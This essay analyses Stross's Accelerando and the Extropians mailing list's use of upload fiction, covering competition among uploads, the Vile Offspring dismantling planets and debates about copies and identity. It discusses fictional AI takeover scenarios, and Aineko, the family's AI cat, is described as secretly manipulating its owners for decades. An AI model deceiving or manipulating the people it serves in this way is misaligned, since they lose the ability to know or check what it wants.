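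Growth slows because the processors run out of material. More than 99 per cent of the planets' mass lies too deep for anyone to reach, so the only way to get much more computing is to take the planets apart. A group of energy brokers breaks up Mercury, and Venus, Mars and the asteroids follow. The builders are making a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of tiny computers around the Sun, with each shell running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Amber repeats her father's estimate that the solar system, rebuilt this way, could support a hundred billion times as many uploads as Earth has people.

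This estimate shows what it costs to leave the Earth alone. The Earth has about 0.3 per cent of the mass of the planets. If capacity depended only on mass, the material in it could run

0.003 × 10<sup>11</sup> = 300 million

times as many people as live on its surface. To anyone who counts only minds or income, a planet with a garden on top is an extraordinary waste, and no hatred of gardens need come into it. The builders do leave the Earth in place for decades, like a historic building in an industrial estate. But their shells block the sunlight, the plants begin to die, and by the 2080s anyone with sense is trying to leave before the builders need the rest.

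In *Reading List* (2011), the programmer John Walker praised this part of the book. He wrote that many people had predicted email but few had predicted spam, and he thought intelligent companies that reproduce were the same kind of surprise. He also thought the plot was essentially that of Ray Kurzweil's book of forecasts, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with additions. That isn't a serious weakness, because the danger doesn't depend on Kurzweil's timetable, which assumes that computing power keeps growing exponentially throughout the century. If the same growth took five hundred years, people would have longer to prepare, but companies that used matter more productively would still outbid them for it.

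### How competition removes human values

The minds that now fill the inner solar system descend partly from uploads and partly from automated companies. The humans on Saturn call them the Vile Offspring.

Competition produced the software corporations. An upload who gives up an inefficient human trait, such as privacy or a reluctance to let anyone rewrite her, can do more with the same hardware. She earns more and buys more hardware. Other uploads must then make the same change or lose part of their share of the computers. The trait can disappear this way even if nobody wants it to and everyone regrets the loss.

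Suppose that 1 per cent of uploads accept the surgery, that their resources then grow by 20 per cent a year, and that everyone else's grow by 10 per cent (both rates are invented). After t years, for every unit the others own, the altered uploads own

(1/99) × (1.2/1.1)<sup>t</sup>

units. After fifty years they have about 44 per cent of everything, and after a hundred years more than 98 per cent. Fast minds could fit the equivalent of those hundred years into a few weeks.

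In this example, the people who refuse the surgery still get richer. After a hundred years of 10 per cent growth, they own nearly 14,000 times what they started with. The newcomers on Saturn are similarly well off, with free food, housing and monster trucks, but the guide calls the place a "poverty-stricken backwater" compared with its neighbours. This kind of growth has to stop when all the matter has an owner. After that, one group can expand only by taking or buying what another has, so a group whose share shrinks has less than it did before.

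*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the novel for not dealing with this stage. It argues that if nothing limits reproduction once everything has an owner, everyone should end up back at subsistence, as in Hanson's argument about wages. This seems right, and it makes the comfortable life on Saturn look temporary.

The latest generation of posthumans is "less overtly hostile to humans, but much more alien" than those of the 2050s and 2070s, yet it is the one about to dismantle the Earth. This is some of the best evidence that malice isn't the problem. MacLeod's Jovians were dangerous because they might want to attack, so Ellen had some reason to ask whether they were honest. Honesty wouldn't help much with the Vile Offspring, because they could truthfully promise never to harm anyone and still buy the land people live on.

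### The dead who never lived

The Vile Offspring spend much of their time exploring every possible human experience "from the inside out", which they do by recreating the dead. They start with a historical person's writings and a genome inferred from surviving relatives, then work backwards to a mind that would fit them. After experiencing life as that mind, they send it to Saturn, where charities give it a body. Counting these simulations and the spare copies of posthumans as people raises the solar system's population from six billion to sixty billion.

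New arrivals on Saturn learn that their memories are fabrications and that they have never been alive. They have no claim to the original person's property, though they may take that person's name if he or she is confirmed dead. Anyone who suspects that he or she is a fictional character must tell the city immediately.

These people aren't uploads, because nobody scanned them. The teacher in "Learning to Be Me" had decades of signals from a living brain and still produced a jewel that soon stopped behaving like its owner. Letters and diaries contain far less information, and many different minds could have written the same ones. The charities are therefore right to treat a new arrival as a free individual rather than a dead person returned.

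Nobody on Saturn knows why the Vile Offspring create frightened people who remember dying, use them and throw them out. The suggested motives include historical research, role-playing, revenge and "economic forgery". The Vile Offspring are still interested in human beings but have no concern for them, though someone who hoped that uploads would stay human might have expected the two to go together.

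The LessWrong post also notes that Stross leaves it unclear whether the Vile Offspring are conscious. If they aren't, Penrose's worry about one patient on Moravec's operating table would apply to a whole civilisation. It would have replaced its awareness piece by piece because each replacement was more efficient.

### The alien bank

Amber's copy has already seen how this might end. The device her crew finds is a router in a network that links distant star systems. They send themselves through it, and she wakes in a simulated bedroom. A ghostly figure tells her she has been dead for a third of a million years and that her species is extinct. It wants her to get rid of a monster running loose nearby.

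Almost all of this is false. She is roughly sixteen light years from Earth, and only minutes have passed. The monster is Aineko, her family's robot cat, which the aliens have edited out of her memory. The aliens are software companies that use captured minds as money. "We came in through the coin slot," says Pierre, her lover, so they shouldn't be surprised to have ended up in the bank. The companies live in an abandoned Matrioshka brain about 400 times as massive as the Earth.

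The crew can't find the people who built the place. Amber guesses that the builders' own allocation systems consumed them. When such systems become complex enough, she says, "if you don't jump to get out of their way, they'll reallocate you." Pierre thinks that a young civilisation might have joined the network, developed a taste for foreign luxuries and traded its own minds for them, until only the companies were left. Both admit that they are speculating. They have seen only one ruin, and a war or a plague could also have emptied it. Still, it is the only place in the novel where such companies have been on their own for a very long time. The companies there haven't built anything better than what they inherited, and they live by robbing travellers.

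The companies are also surprisingly easy to cheat. Sadeq builds a simulation of an Iranian city and fills it with mindless figures. The crew lets the Wunch, a gang of parasitic aliens, move into these bodies, then sells the whole thing to the companies as a human nation of millions in exchange for a way home. Although the companies use minds as money, they fail to spot the counterfeit, perhaps because they have no use for individuality and have never had to learn what a population of individuals looks like.

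The uploads win the confrontation even though they lose the economic competition, which fits the idea that the companies are efficient without being wise. A good trick may get a ship out of a bank, but it won't hold on to a planet for a century, so the victory doesn't offer much hope to the people back home.

### Aineko

The crew escapes only because of the cat, Aineko, which begins as a Sony toy that Manfred upgrades in his spare time. Pamela, who has an amateur interest in cat anatomy, makes it more feline. Aineko is a de novo AI by Hanson's definition, since it isn't a copy of any particular brain. The alien companies can't rewrite it because Pamela kept updating the copyright protection on its personality. Protection designed to stop people from copying someone else's property therefore leaves Aineko safer than the free humans, whose minds the companies edit almost at once.

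Aineko, Manfred's cat, manipulates the Macxes for decades. By Pamela's account, it carried Manfred's plan to Amber when she was twelve, turned her against her mother and helped her escape to Jupiter. Later it encouraged the speculation that ruined the Ring Imperium. Pamela is biased, since she blames Manfred and Aineko for how most of her life turned out, but Stross later said in a comment on the LessWrong post that Aineko isn't benevolent. By the 2080s the cat runs a city on Saturn.

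Nobody in the Macx family guards against Aineko, because they are all used to having a cat. It purrs, sleeps on pillows and makes rude remarks. In "Troubadour" it watches Manfred suffer in his dreams and doesn't care, as long as its power supply is clean. Ellen at least knew that the Jovians might deceive her. The Macxes have lived with a more capable mind since before Amber was born, and being fond of it doesn't help them know what it wants.

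Still, people under Aineko's protection do far better than people in the path of the Vile Offspring, because Aineko has some use for them and the companies have none. Much like real cats living with people, the family is safe only as long as it remains useful or amusing to something it can't understand or replace.

### Whether anyone would stay at home

The weakest part of the forecast is the humans' escape. In the last chapter they live around brown dwarfs, far from the bright stars, and do rather well. Stross needs a reason why the fast minds don't follow them. Su Ang suggests that a Matrioshka civilisation grows too big and complicated to travel, and Pierre points out that anyone who moves far off needs a very long time to catch up on the news. One reader of the LessWrong post argued that the economy at home would have changed a billion times before a probe could reach another star, so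 nobody there would ever find the trip worth paying for.

That might keep the cleverest minds at home, but it wouldn't stop the lobsters, who wanted to leave from the start, care nothing for the latest news, and know how to run a factory that copies itself. Plenty of other creatures of middling intelligence should be in the same position, and they should have filled the galaxy long ago. The LessWrong post similarly objects that a single group that wanted to expand would be enough, and that surely someone would rather rule an empty star system than live in the slums of a full one. The reader who had explained the economics didn't believe the argument either, because traders could sell a claim on a distant star through a long series of short contracts, each valuable because of the next.

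Physics raises a further difficulty. The posthumans of the 2070s supposedly crowd towards the Sun for warmth as well as company. But the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit is

E = kT ln 2,

where T is its temperature and k is a constant of nature. In Stross's Matrioshka brain the innermost computers run near the melting point of iron, about 1,800 degrees above absolute zero, and the outermost at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, about 77. Erasing a bit can therefore cost about twenty-three times less energy in the outer shell. There is far more sunlight further in, and signals don't have to travel so far, so some crowding makes sense. But a competitor looking for efficiency would also want the cold places where the humans are hiding.

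These objections imply a worse outlook for humans than the novel presents. If expansion benefits the companies, they should follow people to the brown dwarfs too. The LessWrong post treats the novel as about as optimistic as such a world could plausibly be, but disputes that humans would survive as well as they do in it.

A different complaint is that the main characters' lives change less and less as everything else changes faster, which seems hard to reconcile with exponential change. In the 2070s, Sirhan and Pamela still eat melon at a long table and quarrel about his upbringing. Selection may explain this. The people who changed most have left the story, because nobody could write their dialogue. Those who remain refused the surgery, and free housing lets them stay much as they were.

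The Stone City's piece *Accelerando* (2005) argued that Stross changed his mind partway through the novel. It says he accidentally describes a paradise in which posthumans have given up competing for resources, then drops it around the seventh chapter, when he must have noticed that it was unstable. The plot partly supports this, since death is abolished and a thousand ideologies flourish in the fifth chapter, and Economics 2.0 has taken over by the seventh. But the predatory companies arrive in the sixth chapter, and Microsoft's fragments were already multiplying in the first. Whether or not Stross planned it, his premise implies that such a paradise lasts only until somebody gains by leaving it.

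### What law could change

Saturn bans slavery, unlimited self-copying machines and limited liability companies. The owners of a limited company can lose only what they put into it, which encourages investment but also lets the company do more damage than anyone will ever pay for. When such companies own one another in a circle, as Manfred's do, no person is answerable for them. A milder law would allow companies but require every chain of ownership to end in a person. Pamela's lawyer would then have had someone to sue, and a company trying to buy Mercury would ultimately have been owned by a person who might object.

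In "Lobsters", Pamela wants Manfred to come home and pay his share of tax, because millions of people are about to retire and somebody has to look after them. This is sensible, though Stross makes her cruel enough that readers can easily miss it. Manfred gives away ideas worth fortunes, often to people who use them to replace workers, and trusts that abundance will solve the remaining problems. If he had paid the tax, or had given every citizen a share in his companies, some of the wealth would have reached people about to lose their jobs. Hanson had suggested much the same thing in 1994.

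Shares would not have saved the planets, though, because an owner of one ten-billionth of Mercury would probably have sold and been rich for a while. Keeping the Earth as it is requires somebody who can refuse to sell at any price and enforce that refusal against a buyer who thinks a thousand times faster.

Any of these laws would therefore have to come early. When Manfred tells Franklin that today's precedent determines how people do things tomorrow, humans still make all the laws and own nearly everything. By the 2030s, humans do a hundred-thousandth of the thinking, and companies reproduce faster than a court can serve papers. Saturn passed its ban after the disaster, and the ban applies only there. The city relies on Aineko to keep the Vile Offspring out.

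## How members of the Extropians list used the stories in argument

Stross was arguing about uploads on the Extropians list at least eighteen months before "Lobsters" appeared, and the people he argued with had read many of the same books. Their posts show which stories they recommended to one another and what they used them for.

The public record has gaps. When Yudkowsky lamented the loss of the list's early posts in June 1999, Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, told him the same day to relax, because an archive existed. Harvey Newstrom, the member who had alarmed him, had also said that the archives were not public. The first reactions to *Permutation City* may therefore survive, but outsiders can't read them. According to a comment on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the archive of the later list begins about a year and a half after the older one ends.

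### What Sandberg told people to read

In February 1998 a member called Stephen May asked whether anyone had put a good list of posthuman fiction on the web. Sandberg knew of several transhumanist lists but none devoted to posthumans, so he suggested his own. It began with Egan's *Permutation City*, *Diaspora* and some of the stories in *Axiomatic*, followed by Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Stross's early novel *Scratch Monkey* and three novels by the American writer Linda Nagata. The remaining books went back as far as Olaf Stapledon's work in the 1930s.

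Sandberg posted another list that August. He said it was "in no particular order", but Egan again came first. Sandberg conceded that some readers found Egan dry, but thought his ideas "wonderfully up-to date". Stross was no longer on the list. Iain Banks had been added for his Culture novels. Sandberg thought the civilisation in them looked fun, although Banks was often cruel to his heroes. Most of the comments praise a book's ideas or scale. The description of Stapledon as "Pessimistic but grand" is about the closest the list comes to a warning.

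The Transhuman Page on Sandberg's website had a longer guide, *Transhumanist Reading*. It recommended Egan for his treatment of identity, ethics, uploading and "modification of the mind", and called several of Stross's stories "rather dark". It described *Scratch Monkey* as set in a future where self-copying probes build an interstellar computer network to house the uploaded dead, and artificial intelligences rule it. The story deals directly with how uploads might fare against minds that were never human. Readers had to write to Stross for a password, however, which probably limited its readership.

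The guide also linked to Robert Munafo's story *Uploading*, subtitled "A Little Wishful Fiction", which reached the list in January 1998. It describes an operation in which artificial neurons gradually take on a patient's patterns of thought. Cautious patients worry that the new brain will influence the old one as much as the old influences the new. In the story, this doesn't happen because the new neurons start out in a fast-learning mode, like those in a small child's speech centres. Egan's jewel also learned fast, but it stopped behaving like its owner once nothing was correcting it.

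None of these lists includes MacLeod, the novelist who was hardest on people like the Extropians, although *The Stone Canal* had come out in 1996. Members of the Extropians list noticed him late. When Hanson wrote about *The Cassini Division* in October 2000, he searched the archives and couldn't find any mention of it, though he thought he remembered some discussion.

A recommendation also doesn't show that anyone followed it. Sullivan, who wrote some of the list's most detailed posts about novels, admitted in November 1997 that he hadn't read much fiction with uploading in it.

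### The copy and the lethal injection

Members used the stories mainly to argue about whether a copy of a person is that person. In October 1996 James Rogers asked the list to imagine a perfect copy of someone's brain running on an "Acme Ultracomputer X-1000". He argued that the computer would have the person's memories and thoughts but the person's thread of consciousness would still be in the brain, so uploading would only start a second thread that believed it was the first.

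Broderick answered that Egan was exploring every variation on this theme, particularly in *Permutation City* and the forthcoming *Diaspora*. His own view was that "obviously a non-destructive copy of a functioning person is another person." If somebody offered him a lethal injection in exchange for a perfect copy of himself, or a hundred of them, he would "mutter a very rude word and go home". He was equally scornful of the physicist Frank Tipler, who had claimed that an exact emulation of a person would be that person even if somebody built it 100 billion years later.

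Broderick's argument would be just as strong without Egan's novels. He thought his conclusion was obvious, and mentioned them as a good collection of cases. An opponent could also have cited *Permutation City*. In the novel, Paul decides that he and Durham are different people, which fits Broderick's view, but the dust theory implies that a dead Copy continues wherever its next moment occurs, which is closer to Tipler's.

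Broderick also admitted in brackets that, in a sense, time destroys each of us and puts an updated copy in our place. Tipler might have asked why Broderick accepted this every day but refused the injection. The best reply is probably that the injection kills a man who could have gone home, while ageing leaves nobody behind to be killed. Broderick didn't state this reply, and Egan's novel doesn't settle the question.

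### Finney's sign

In February 1997 Finney turned part of the plot of *Permutation City* into a thought experiment he said he could accept. He imagined that he was already an upload and made a copy of himself. The copy would wake up in front of a sign reading "you are the copy", and the computer would delete it in less than a second. He argued that little would be lost, because the copy would have so little experience that the other Finney lacked. Still, he admitted that the copy would die and that going through with it would take some courage. He pictured himself seeing the sign, squeezing his eyes shut and waiting.

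If Egan's theory is right, Finney will go on waiting. He reasoned that there are infinitely many universes but only finitely many states his mind can be in, so infinitely many instances of him share any given state. Whatever kills some of them will miss others, so from the inside he should always find that something has saved him. The deletion program might have had a fault, the other Finney might have changed his mind, or, as in the novel, everything might turn out to be an insane fantasy from which he must now recover. He concluded that everyone who has ever died is still alive somewhere, including the cavemen, though he admitted that he didn't know how they had survived and could only suggest that aliens might have rescued them.

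The usual way to test such a theory is to try to kill yourself, which has an obvious drawback if the theory is wrong. Finney liked his version because the only life at stake is a copy less than a second old. But he saw that it might tell him nothing. If he finds himself as the original, he watches the copy disappear and can't know whether it survived in another universe. Repeating the experiment seems to help. If each run is like a coin toss, the chance that he will have been the copy at least once in ten runs is

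1 − (1/2)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.999.

But the Finney left in the laboratory after a normal series of runs is always the one who has never seen the sign, so he will report the same thing whether Egan's theory is true or false.

Finney's experiment is much kinder than Durham's. Durham's copy, Paul, had days to become someone else and no way out, while Finney's copy agreed to its fate a moment earlier and has no time to change its mind. By Moravec's standard, ending Finney's copy is hardly a death. Five years later, though, the golems in Brin's *Kiln People* disturbed Finney. His two opinions are consistent, because a golem has a whole day of its own to lose and someone has designed it not to care.

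Finney didn't believe the theory he was testing. In October 1997, in a discussion of what extropians should read, he said that *Permutation City* was flawed in two ways. He found it implausible that every possible computation exists and that a more detailed simulation could destroy a less detailed one. He also found it an implausible coincidence that one man's brain, after a real upload, should be in exactly the same state as the brain of a madman in another universe who only thinks he has been uploaded. He agreed that this was bound to happen somewhere if there were infinitely many universes, but said that he might equally be an insane alien who had imagined all of human history, including Hal Finney, and he didn't believe that either.

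Both complaints concern the dust theory. Finney didn't mention the Copies who can't afford computer time, or Peer, who carves table legs, and neither part of the novel depends on the theory.

Members argued about identity for years without settling the question. In May 2001 Newstrom complained that people kept turning up to insist that a copy was an acceptable way to upload. He said this was a frequently asked question with no agreed answer, since each side found its own answer obvious. Another member protested, "We have standards here," and found the lack of progress "disconcerting."

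### A reply from Egan

In a November 1996 thread called "Upload rehearsal?", Sandberg said he somewhat envied the characters in *Permutation City* their unlimited computing power. A member called Hara Ra replied that this was the part of the book that hadn't worked, because the characters moved into more and more complicated worlds and conveniently forgot that a physical machine somewhere was running them all.

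Sandberg reminded Hara Ra of the dust theory, then raised a problem of his own. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a region of space can hold, so if the whole universe is finite, the dust might run out and the city would have to stop growing. Yet under its own laws the city is mathematically certain to grow for ever. Sandberg concluded that either the universe is infinite or the city runs on mathematics rather than matter.

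Broderick forwarded this to Egan and posted his reply with permission. Egan replied that the amount of dust makes no difference. If the same speck can appear in any number of patterns, nobody could tell a universe with many ones and zeros from a universe with a single one and a single zero, used repeatedly. Our universe could be finite and the city could grow for ever, and both could still be arrangements of the same two specks. He thought it simplest to assume that only two specks exist.

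This answers Sandberg, but it worsens the weakness other readers complained about. The fewer specks the theory requires, the more it depends on whatever arranges them into patterns.

Hara Ra had come close to the more practical question of who owns the physical machine and pays for it. Hara Ra pointed out that on limited hardware a simulated second might take a million years, and that the people inside wouldn't notice. Sandberg answered that this wouldn't matter to a member of Solipsist Nation. Peer takes the same view in *Permutation City* and Kate objects to it, but Broderick, Sandberg and Egan didn't raise her objection in their posts. Egan was willing to answer questions, but list members asked him how much dust there was, not about the novel's characters who can't pay for their computers.

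### *Diaspora* as a marvel

*Diaspora by Greg Egan* (Sandberg, 1997) began with a "micro review" that read "WOW!!!" Sandberg liked the wormholes, the multidimensional physics and the aliens, and he admired Egan for showing in detail how the miracles worked. At one point he had to look up his old notes on topology and sketch diagrams of fibre bundles. He wrote that the tension came less from the plot than from wondering how Egan would outdo the latest marvel.

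Sandberg did notice that the citizens copy themselves, merge and rewrite parts of their minds, and he was puzzled that they still seem "pretty human". He explained that readers have to be able to identify with the characters. That is very likely true, but it also means that the novel's uploads are stable and peaceful partly because fiction needs relatable characters, which weakens the novel as evidence about real uploads. Sandberg didn't draw that conclusion.

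Sandberg presents gamma-ray bursters as one of the book's attractions. He doesn't mention Inoshiro's sealed outlook or what the bursters do to the Earth. He had good reason not to give away the plot in a short review, so these omissions are weak evidence of what he thought. Still, anyone using the review to decide whether to read the book would have expected wonders and had no idea that it also contained warnings.

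By 2000 Egan's novels had become something like required reading. Broderick (2000), in *what it's like to be uploaded*, named *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* and said that anyone with a new model of the uploaded experience would have to "tussle with" Egan's versions. He meant the experience of being an upload, not what uploads might do to other people or to themselves. A month later an academic journal published Farnell's study of *Permutation City*, which opened with Egan's question about where self-transformation ends and death begins. Broderick, Finney and Sandberg hadn't taken up that question in any of these posts.

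### What a mention can prove

It is easy to read too much into all this. People who love a novel mention it whether or not it has changed their minds. Suppose that nine in ten members whom a novel had persuaded of something would go on to mention it on the list, and that eight in ten of those who had simply enjoyed it would do so too (both figures are invented). A mention then multiplies the odds that the novel persuaded someone by only

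0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.1.

If the odds were one to ten beforehand, they are now about one to nine.

In these posts, Broderick, Finney and Sandberg never say that a story overturned an opinion they had held, which would be much better evidence that the fiction changed minds. Broderick used Egan to illustrate a view he already held, and Finney borrowed a plot to test a theory he went on to reject. Members also treated the stories as a record of who had already thought of an idea. When somebody suggested in April 2001 that a portable computer might learn to imitate its owner and take over at death, Fehlinger replied that Egan had already written about this in "Learning to Be Me". He added that the "creepy part" was that people in the story don't wait until they die.

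A member's failure to mention a story also proves little, since a reader may absorb an idea from a story and forget where it came from, as Egan did with Dennett's story. Some of the list's vocabulary came from novels. Yudkowsky wrote about superhuman minds as Powers, and Sullivan called such a mind a "Vingean Power", after the beings in *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Using Vinge's word may have made it easier to share his picture of these minds, but people also use borrowed words because they are short.

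### Arguing from MacLeod

Posts that use fiction to discuss slavery, wages, changing values or competition with AI are much rarer. A search of the public archive turned up one substantial argument, about *The Cassini Division* in October 2000, and the short exchange about *Kiln People* in 2002. In the argument about MacLeod, five people wrote at least ten posts about the danger from uploads or the book's attitude to them, and Hanson wrote half of these posts. The search was partial and could easily have missed posts about Peer's self-editing or about *Scratch Monkey*. *Extropians*, the archive's index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages, and none of the subject lines mentions Egan, MacLeod, Vinge or Stross. But subject lines are a poor guide, since Fehlinger's remark about the jewel appeared under "Extropian Events".

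Hanson came closer than any other member to letting a novel change his mind, though after considering its criticism of transhumanists he rejected it. He said he had read MacLeod's book "as a critique of us" and wanted to take it to heart, because it expressed a common feeling about what was wrong with transhumanists. He compared its villains with the Ferengi, the ugly and greedy traders of *Star Trek*, who are useful to have around as long as nobody gives them power. He thought the same feeling explained why people disliked cryonics.

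Broderick doubted that the book made any such charge. He argued that any bias against uploads was an accident of the stories MacLeod told, and that one could equally conclude from them that MacLeod favoured mechanical computers. Hanson answered that a novel has a point of view whatever its author believes. He judged academic articles the same way, by the argument on the page, even if the author had reached the opposite conclusion elsewhere.

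The comparison with an article is limited, because a reader can check an article's reasons, while MacLeod's posthumans come to a bad end because MacLeod decided that they would. Hanson partly conceded this when he agreed with Lias that the posthumans were implausibly inept. The novel is quite useful as evidence of what outsiders fear, which was Hanson's original purpose, but it can't show how likely the fear is to come true.

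Hanson mentioned in his plot summary that the Outwarders use millions of copies as slaves, but nobody in the ten posts discussed what that would mean for the copies. The posters were more interested in whether posthumans are a threat to humans or humanity's proper heirs. Broderick pointed out that parents usually welcome their children as successors, and said the trick was to decide "whether mind children count as children".

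Sullivan made the best use of fiction in the thread by comparing two authors. In Banks's Culture novels, humans accept life as the "pets and parasites" of vastly cleverer machines, which they designed to be that way. MacLeod's Solar Union faces minds with a more aggressive background and is readier to attack them. The comparison suggests that a mind built to be kind might be safer than one that used to be a person, and this point doesn't depend on the novels.

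### Arguing without novels

Yudkowsky had already reached that conclusion in March 1999 without mentioning a story. When another member, den Otter, worried about who would become superhuman first, Yudkowsky told him he was "nuts" if he expected anyone to trust a human. Yudkowsky said he knew how human motives worked and how the motives of the AI he was designing would work, and he preferred the AI. He also warned that an uploaded den Otter, once upgraded into a Power, might be unrecognisable as something that had ever been human. This is the strongest form of the argument from value drift, and Yudkowsky used it to recommend building an AI as fast as possible.

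Yudkowsky and den Otter then argued about who should be uploaded first. Yudkowsky expected the first uploads to be "suicide volunteers". Den Otter wanted to start with animals, then move on to people who didn't grasp what being uploaded could do for them. Yudkowsky objected that this would mean grabbing derelicts off the street, but den Otter thought it would be easy to find "clueless" yet eager volunteers, perhaps among serious gamers. Gerry Reich, a character in a story Vinge published four years later, takes a similar approach to recruiting his workers.

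They were still arguing in December, in a thread called "Uploads and betrayal". Yudkowsky offered to upload everyone, start them all at the same moment and walk away, or to write an AI that would keep their upgrades in step. Den Otter was tempted, but pointed out that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide anything in the AI's source code, so the others would still have to trust him.

Stross had found the thread disturbing when he joined it in November 1999. He argued that if Moravec was right about how little computing a human mind needs, there would be plenty for everybody at first, and uploads would have no reason to harm people who hadn't yet uploaded. Competition for resources would come later, perhaps after many years, because it would take so long to turn the whole solar system into computers. "Where's this paranoia coming from?" he asked. In *Accelerando* he wrote about what happens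 when those years are over. A member called 'gene had been more alarmed. In December 1996 he predicted that humans would have to protect their small territory from greedy machines that consumed inhabited planets. The list was discussing this danger nearly nine years before the novel came out, so at least some of the influence probably ran from the list to Stross.

Stross was more worried about governments. He argued that if people can change what they want, others can change it for them, and a state could end discontent by changing what discontented people want. Robert Bradbury, another member, dismissed this as "Horse puckies".

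Bradbury thought that anyone silly enough to leave their wants open to editing over the network deserved the result. The polises of *Diaspora* protect their citizens in roughly the way he had in mind, but he didn't cite the novel. His answer assumes that uploads control the computers they run on. Stross replied that a mind stays private only until somebody has the tools to read it. He pointed to Britain's camera networks and to proposals to lock people up before they had committed a crime. He thought Extropians would be among the first to need adjusting, because they wanted something better than the present culture.

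Hanson asked how well such contented people would compete. He thought that crudely removing unhappiness might put them at a disadvantage, because unhappiness prompts people to try something different. But he added that groups of "happily subservient creatures" might also do very well, even if that offended people. Stross didn't mention *Scratch Monkey* in these posts, where the only references to fiction are a dismissive remark about the Borg, the hive mind in *Star Trek*, and a passing allusion to Orwell's Big Brother.

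Some members had a reason for neglecting the dangers of self-modification. Finney (1998), like Hanson, expected people to be able to copy minds long before they could redesign them. He compared copying to reproducing a Rembrandt and redesigning to "being Rembrandt". For the period in between, he happily imagined an extended family of his own duplicates getting together for reunions. On that view, Peer's troubles would arise only much later. But copying alone is enough to cause the wage problem, so the expected delay doesn't excuse neglecting it.

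Members of the list did discuss wages, but they drew their argument from economics. In *The Economics of Science Fiction*, Hanson complained that writers who got their physics right often relied on "laughable economic assumptions", so he was unlikely to take his forecasts from them. He preferred simple models, including one from 1998 in which machines first raise human wages by doing the few jobs they are best at, then take over most jobs, and wages fall as fast as computer prices. *Racing Toward The Spike*, an essay that uses Broderick's name for the Singularity, quotes Hanson when it predicts that the typical copy would earn barely enough to live on. The essay could have cited the poor Copies in *Permutation City*, but they are poor because computing is expensive, not because there are too many of them.

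Vinge is the novelist most likely to have changed how a member thought. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Vinge's account of wanting interstellar empires, supercomputers and effective immortality, and then finding that such optimism had "inescapable consequences". Yudkowsky concluded that a good philosophy should sometimes contradict the person who holds it. But the passage comes from the foreword to a collection of Vinge's stories, where he explains his reasoning directly rather than through fiction.

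## Later uses of the stories, and the authors' objections

Finney did not mention Peer, the upload who edits himself to love carving table legs, when he listed the faults of *Permutation City* in 1997. In 2008 Yudkowsky made Peer the starting point for Fun Theory, a series of essays on what would make a very long life worth living, and he described the whole series as his reply to Egan. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Complex Novelty*, called the passage about the table legs "utterly horrifying". Peer has carved 162,329 of them by that point in the novel, which would take 444 years at one a day. Yudkowsky wrote that if the future held nothing better, he didn't know whether he could bring himself to try for it, and it was no surprise that people didn't sign up for cryonics.

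### Running out of things to do

Yudkowsky read the scene as a claim that anyone who lives long enough runs out of things worth doing. He agreed that learning something uses up the fun of learning it. Somebody who has never seen a Rubik's cube has to discover that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. They then learn less from a second cube, and a bigger one adds only a little. A clever mind learns faster, so it ought to get bored sooner.

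Yudkowsky answered that a cleverer mind also has far more problems to choose from. He was willing to bet that nobody could train a chimpanzee to solve the cube, let alone understand it. A brain that stores N bits can represent something like 2<sup>N</sup> different problems, but most are too easy, too hard or too much like one it has already solved. Suppose the number worth doing grows only as fast as N², a rate he called ridiculously tiny. With Moravec's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> bits for a human brain, that still leaves 10<sup>30</sup> problems, and someone who solved one every second would need about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years to finish them. The calculation is only an illustration, because Yudkowsky had no way of counting worthwhile problems and picked the square for the sake of argument.

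He also cited the Busy Beaver problem, which asks how long a simple computing machine with a given number of internal states can run before it stops. The longest run is 6 steps with two states, 21 with three, 107 with four and 47,176,870 with five. No single procedure can work out every number in the series, so the supply of new insights might never end. Yudkowsky thought this suggestive but not conclusive. One reader couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than turning another table leg. The essay has no real answer to this objection, because a problem can be new without mattering to anyone.

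Another reader pointed out that Peer's exoself picks his vocations at random, so he took up table legs after group theory and comic opera by chance, not because he had run out of other things to do. The scene therefore isn't evidence about how much there is to do. Yudkowsky's other objection still applies. Peer had altered himself to find table legs satisfying, and a mind that can do that could get as much satisfaction from noughts and crosses, even with an endless supply of good problems.

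Yudkowsky also said more about his debt to Egan than any of the Extropians did in the posts about uploading. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* quotes a review that repeats two of his remarks, that *Permutation City* is "simply the best science-fiction book ever written" and that *Diaspora* "affected my entire train of thought about the Singularity". In the second, Yudkowsky reports that a novel changed his mind, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a recommendation, but he doesn't say which of his thoughts changed or in what direction.

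### Arguing about the dust

Members of LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's essays, also revisited the dust theory. One was still haunted by it more than a year after reading the novel.

Egan doubted the theory because, if it were true, observers surrounded by chaos should vastly outnumber observers in an orderly universe. A member replied that only people in an orderly universe would doubt the theory, so the order shouldn't surprise anyone who doubts it. Others rightly objected that this kind of reasoning could explain away any evidence.

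A more promising defence gives simple worlds extra weight. Suppose that every possible world is the output of some program, and that a program n bits long counts for 2<sup>−n</sup>. A world with simple laws has a short program, while a chaotic one needs a program that lists its accidents one by one. A program only 40 bits shorter gets

2<sup>40</sup> ≈ 1.1 trillion

times the weight, which would make up for being outnumbered by billions to one. But the weighting is a new assumption. Nothing in the dust itself favours short programs, and a theory that needs somebody to add such a rule has lost much of its original appeal, which was that it needed almost nothing.

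Another objection concerned timing. A felt moment seems to last between a fortieth and a quarter of a second, long enough for many events in the brain. If consciousness needs those events to happen in sequence, a single frozen state contains no experience, and shuffling ten thousand of them wouldn't produce any. Paul's smooth count to ten can't settle this, for the reason Egan himself gave.

Some members preferred to ignore the theory because it predicts nothing and nobody can talk to a mind scattered across the universe. Ignoring it is sensible for outsiders but less helpful to an upload who has to decide whether to let somebody switch her off.

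### Hanson's quarrel with science fiction

Hanson was more interested in the wage problem than in the dust theory of Greg Egan's *Permutation City*. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he expanded his 1994 argument about copied workers into a description of a whole society of brain emulations, or "ems". He says in the introduction that he starts from a technology "often foreseen in futurism and science fiction" and works out the consequences with standard theories. He credited novelists with the idea but didn't trust their accounts of its consequences.

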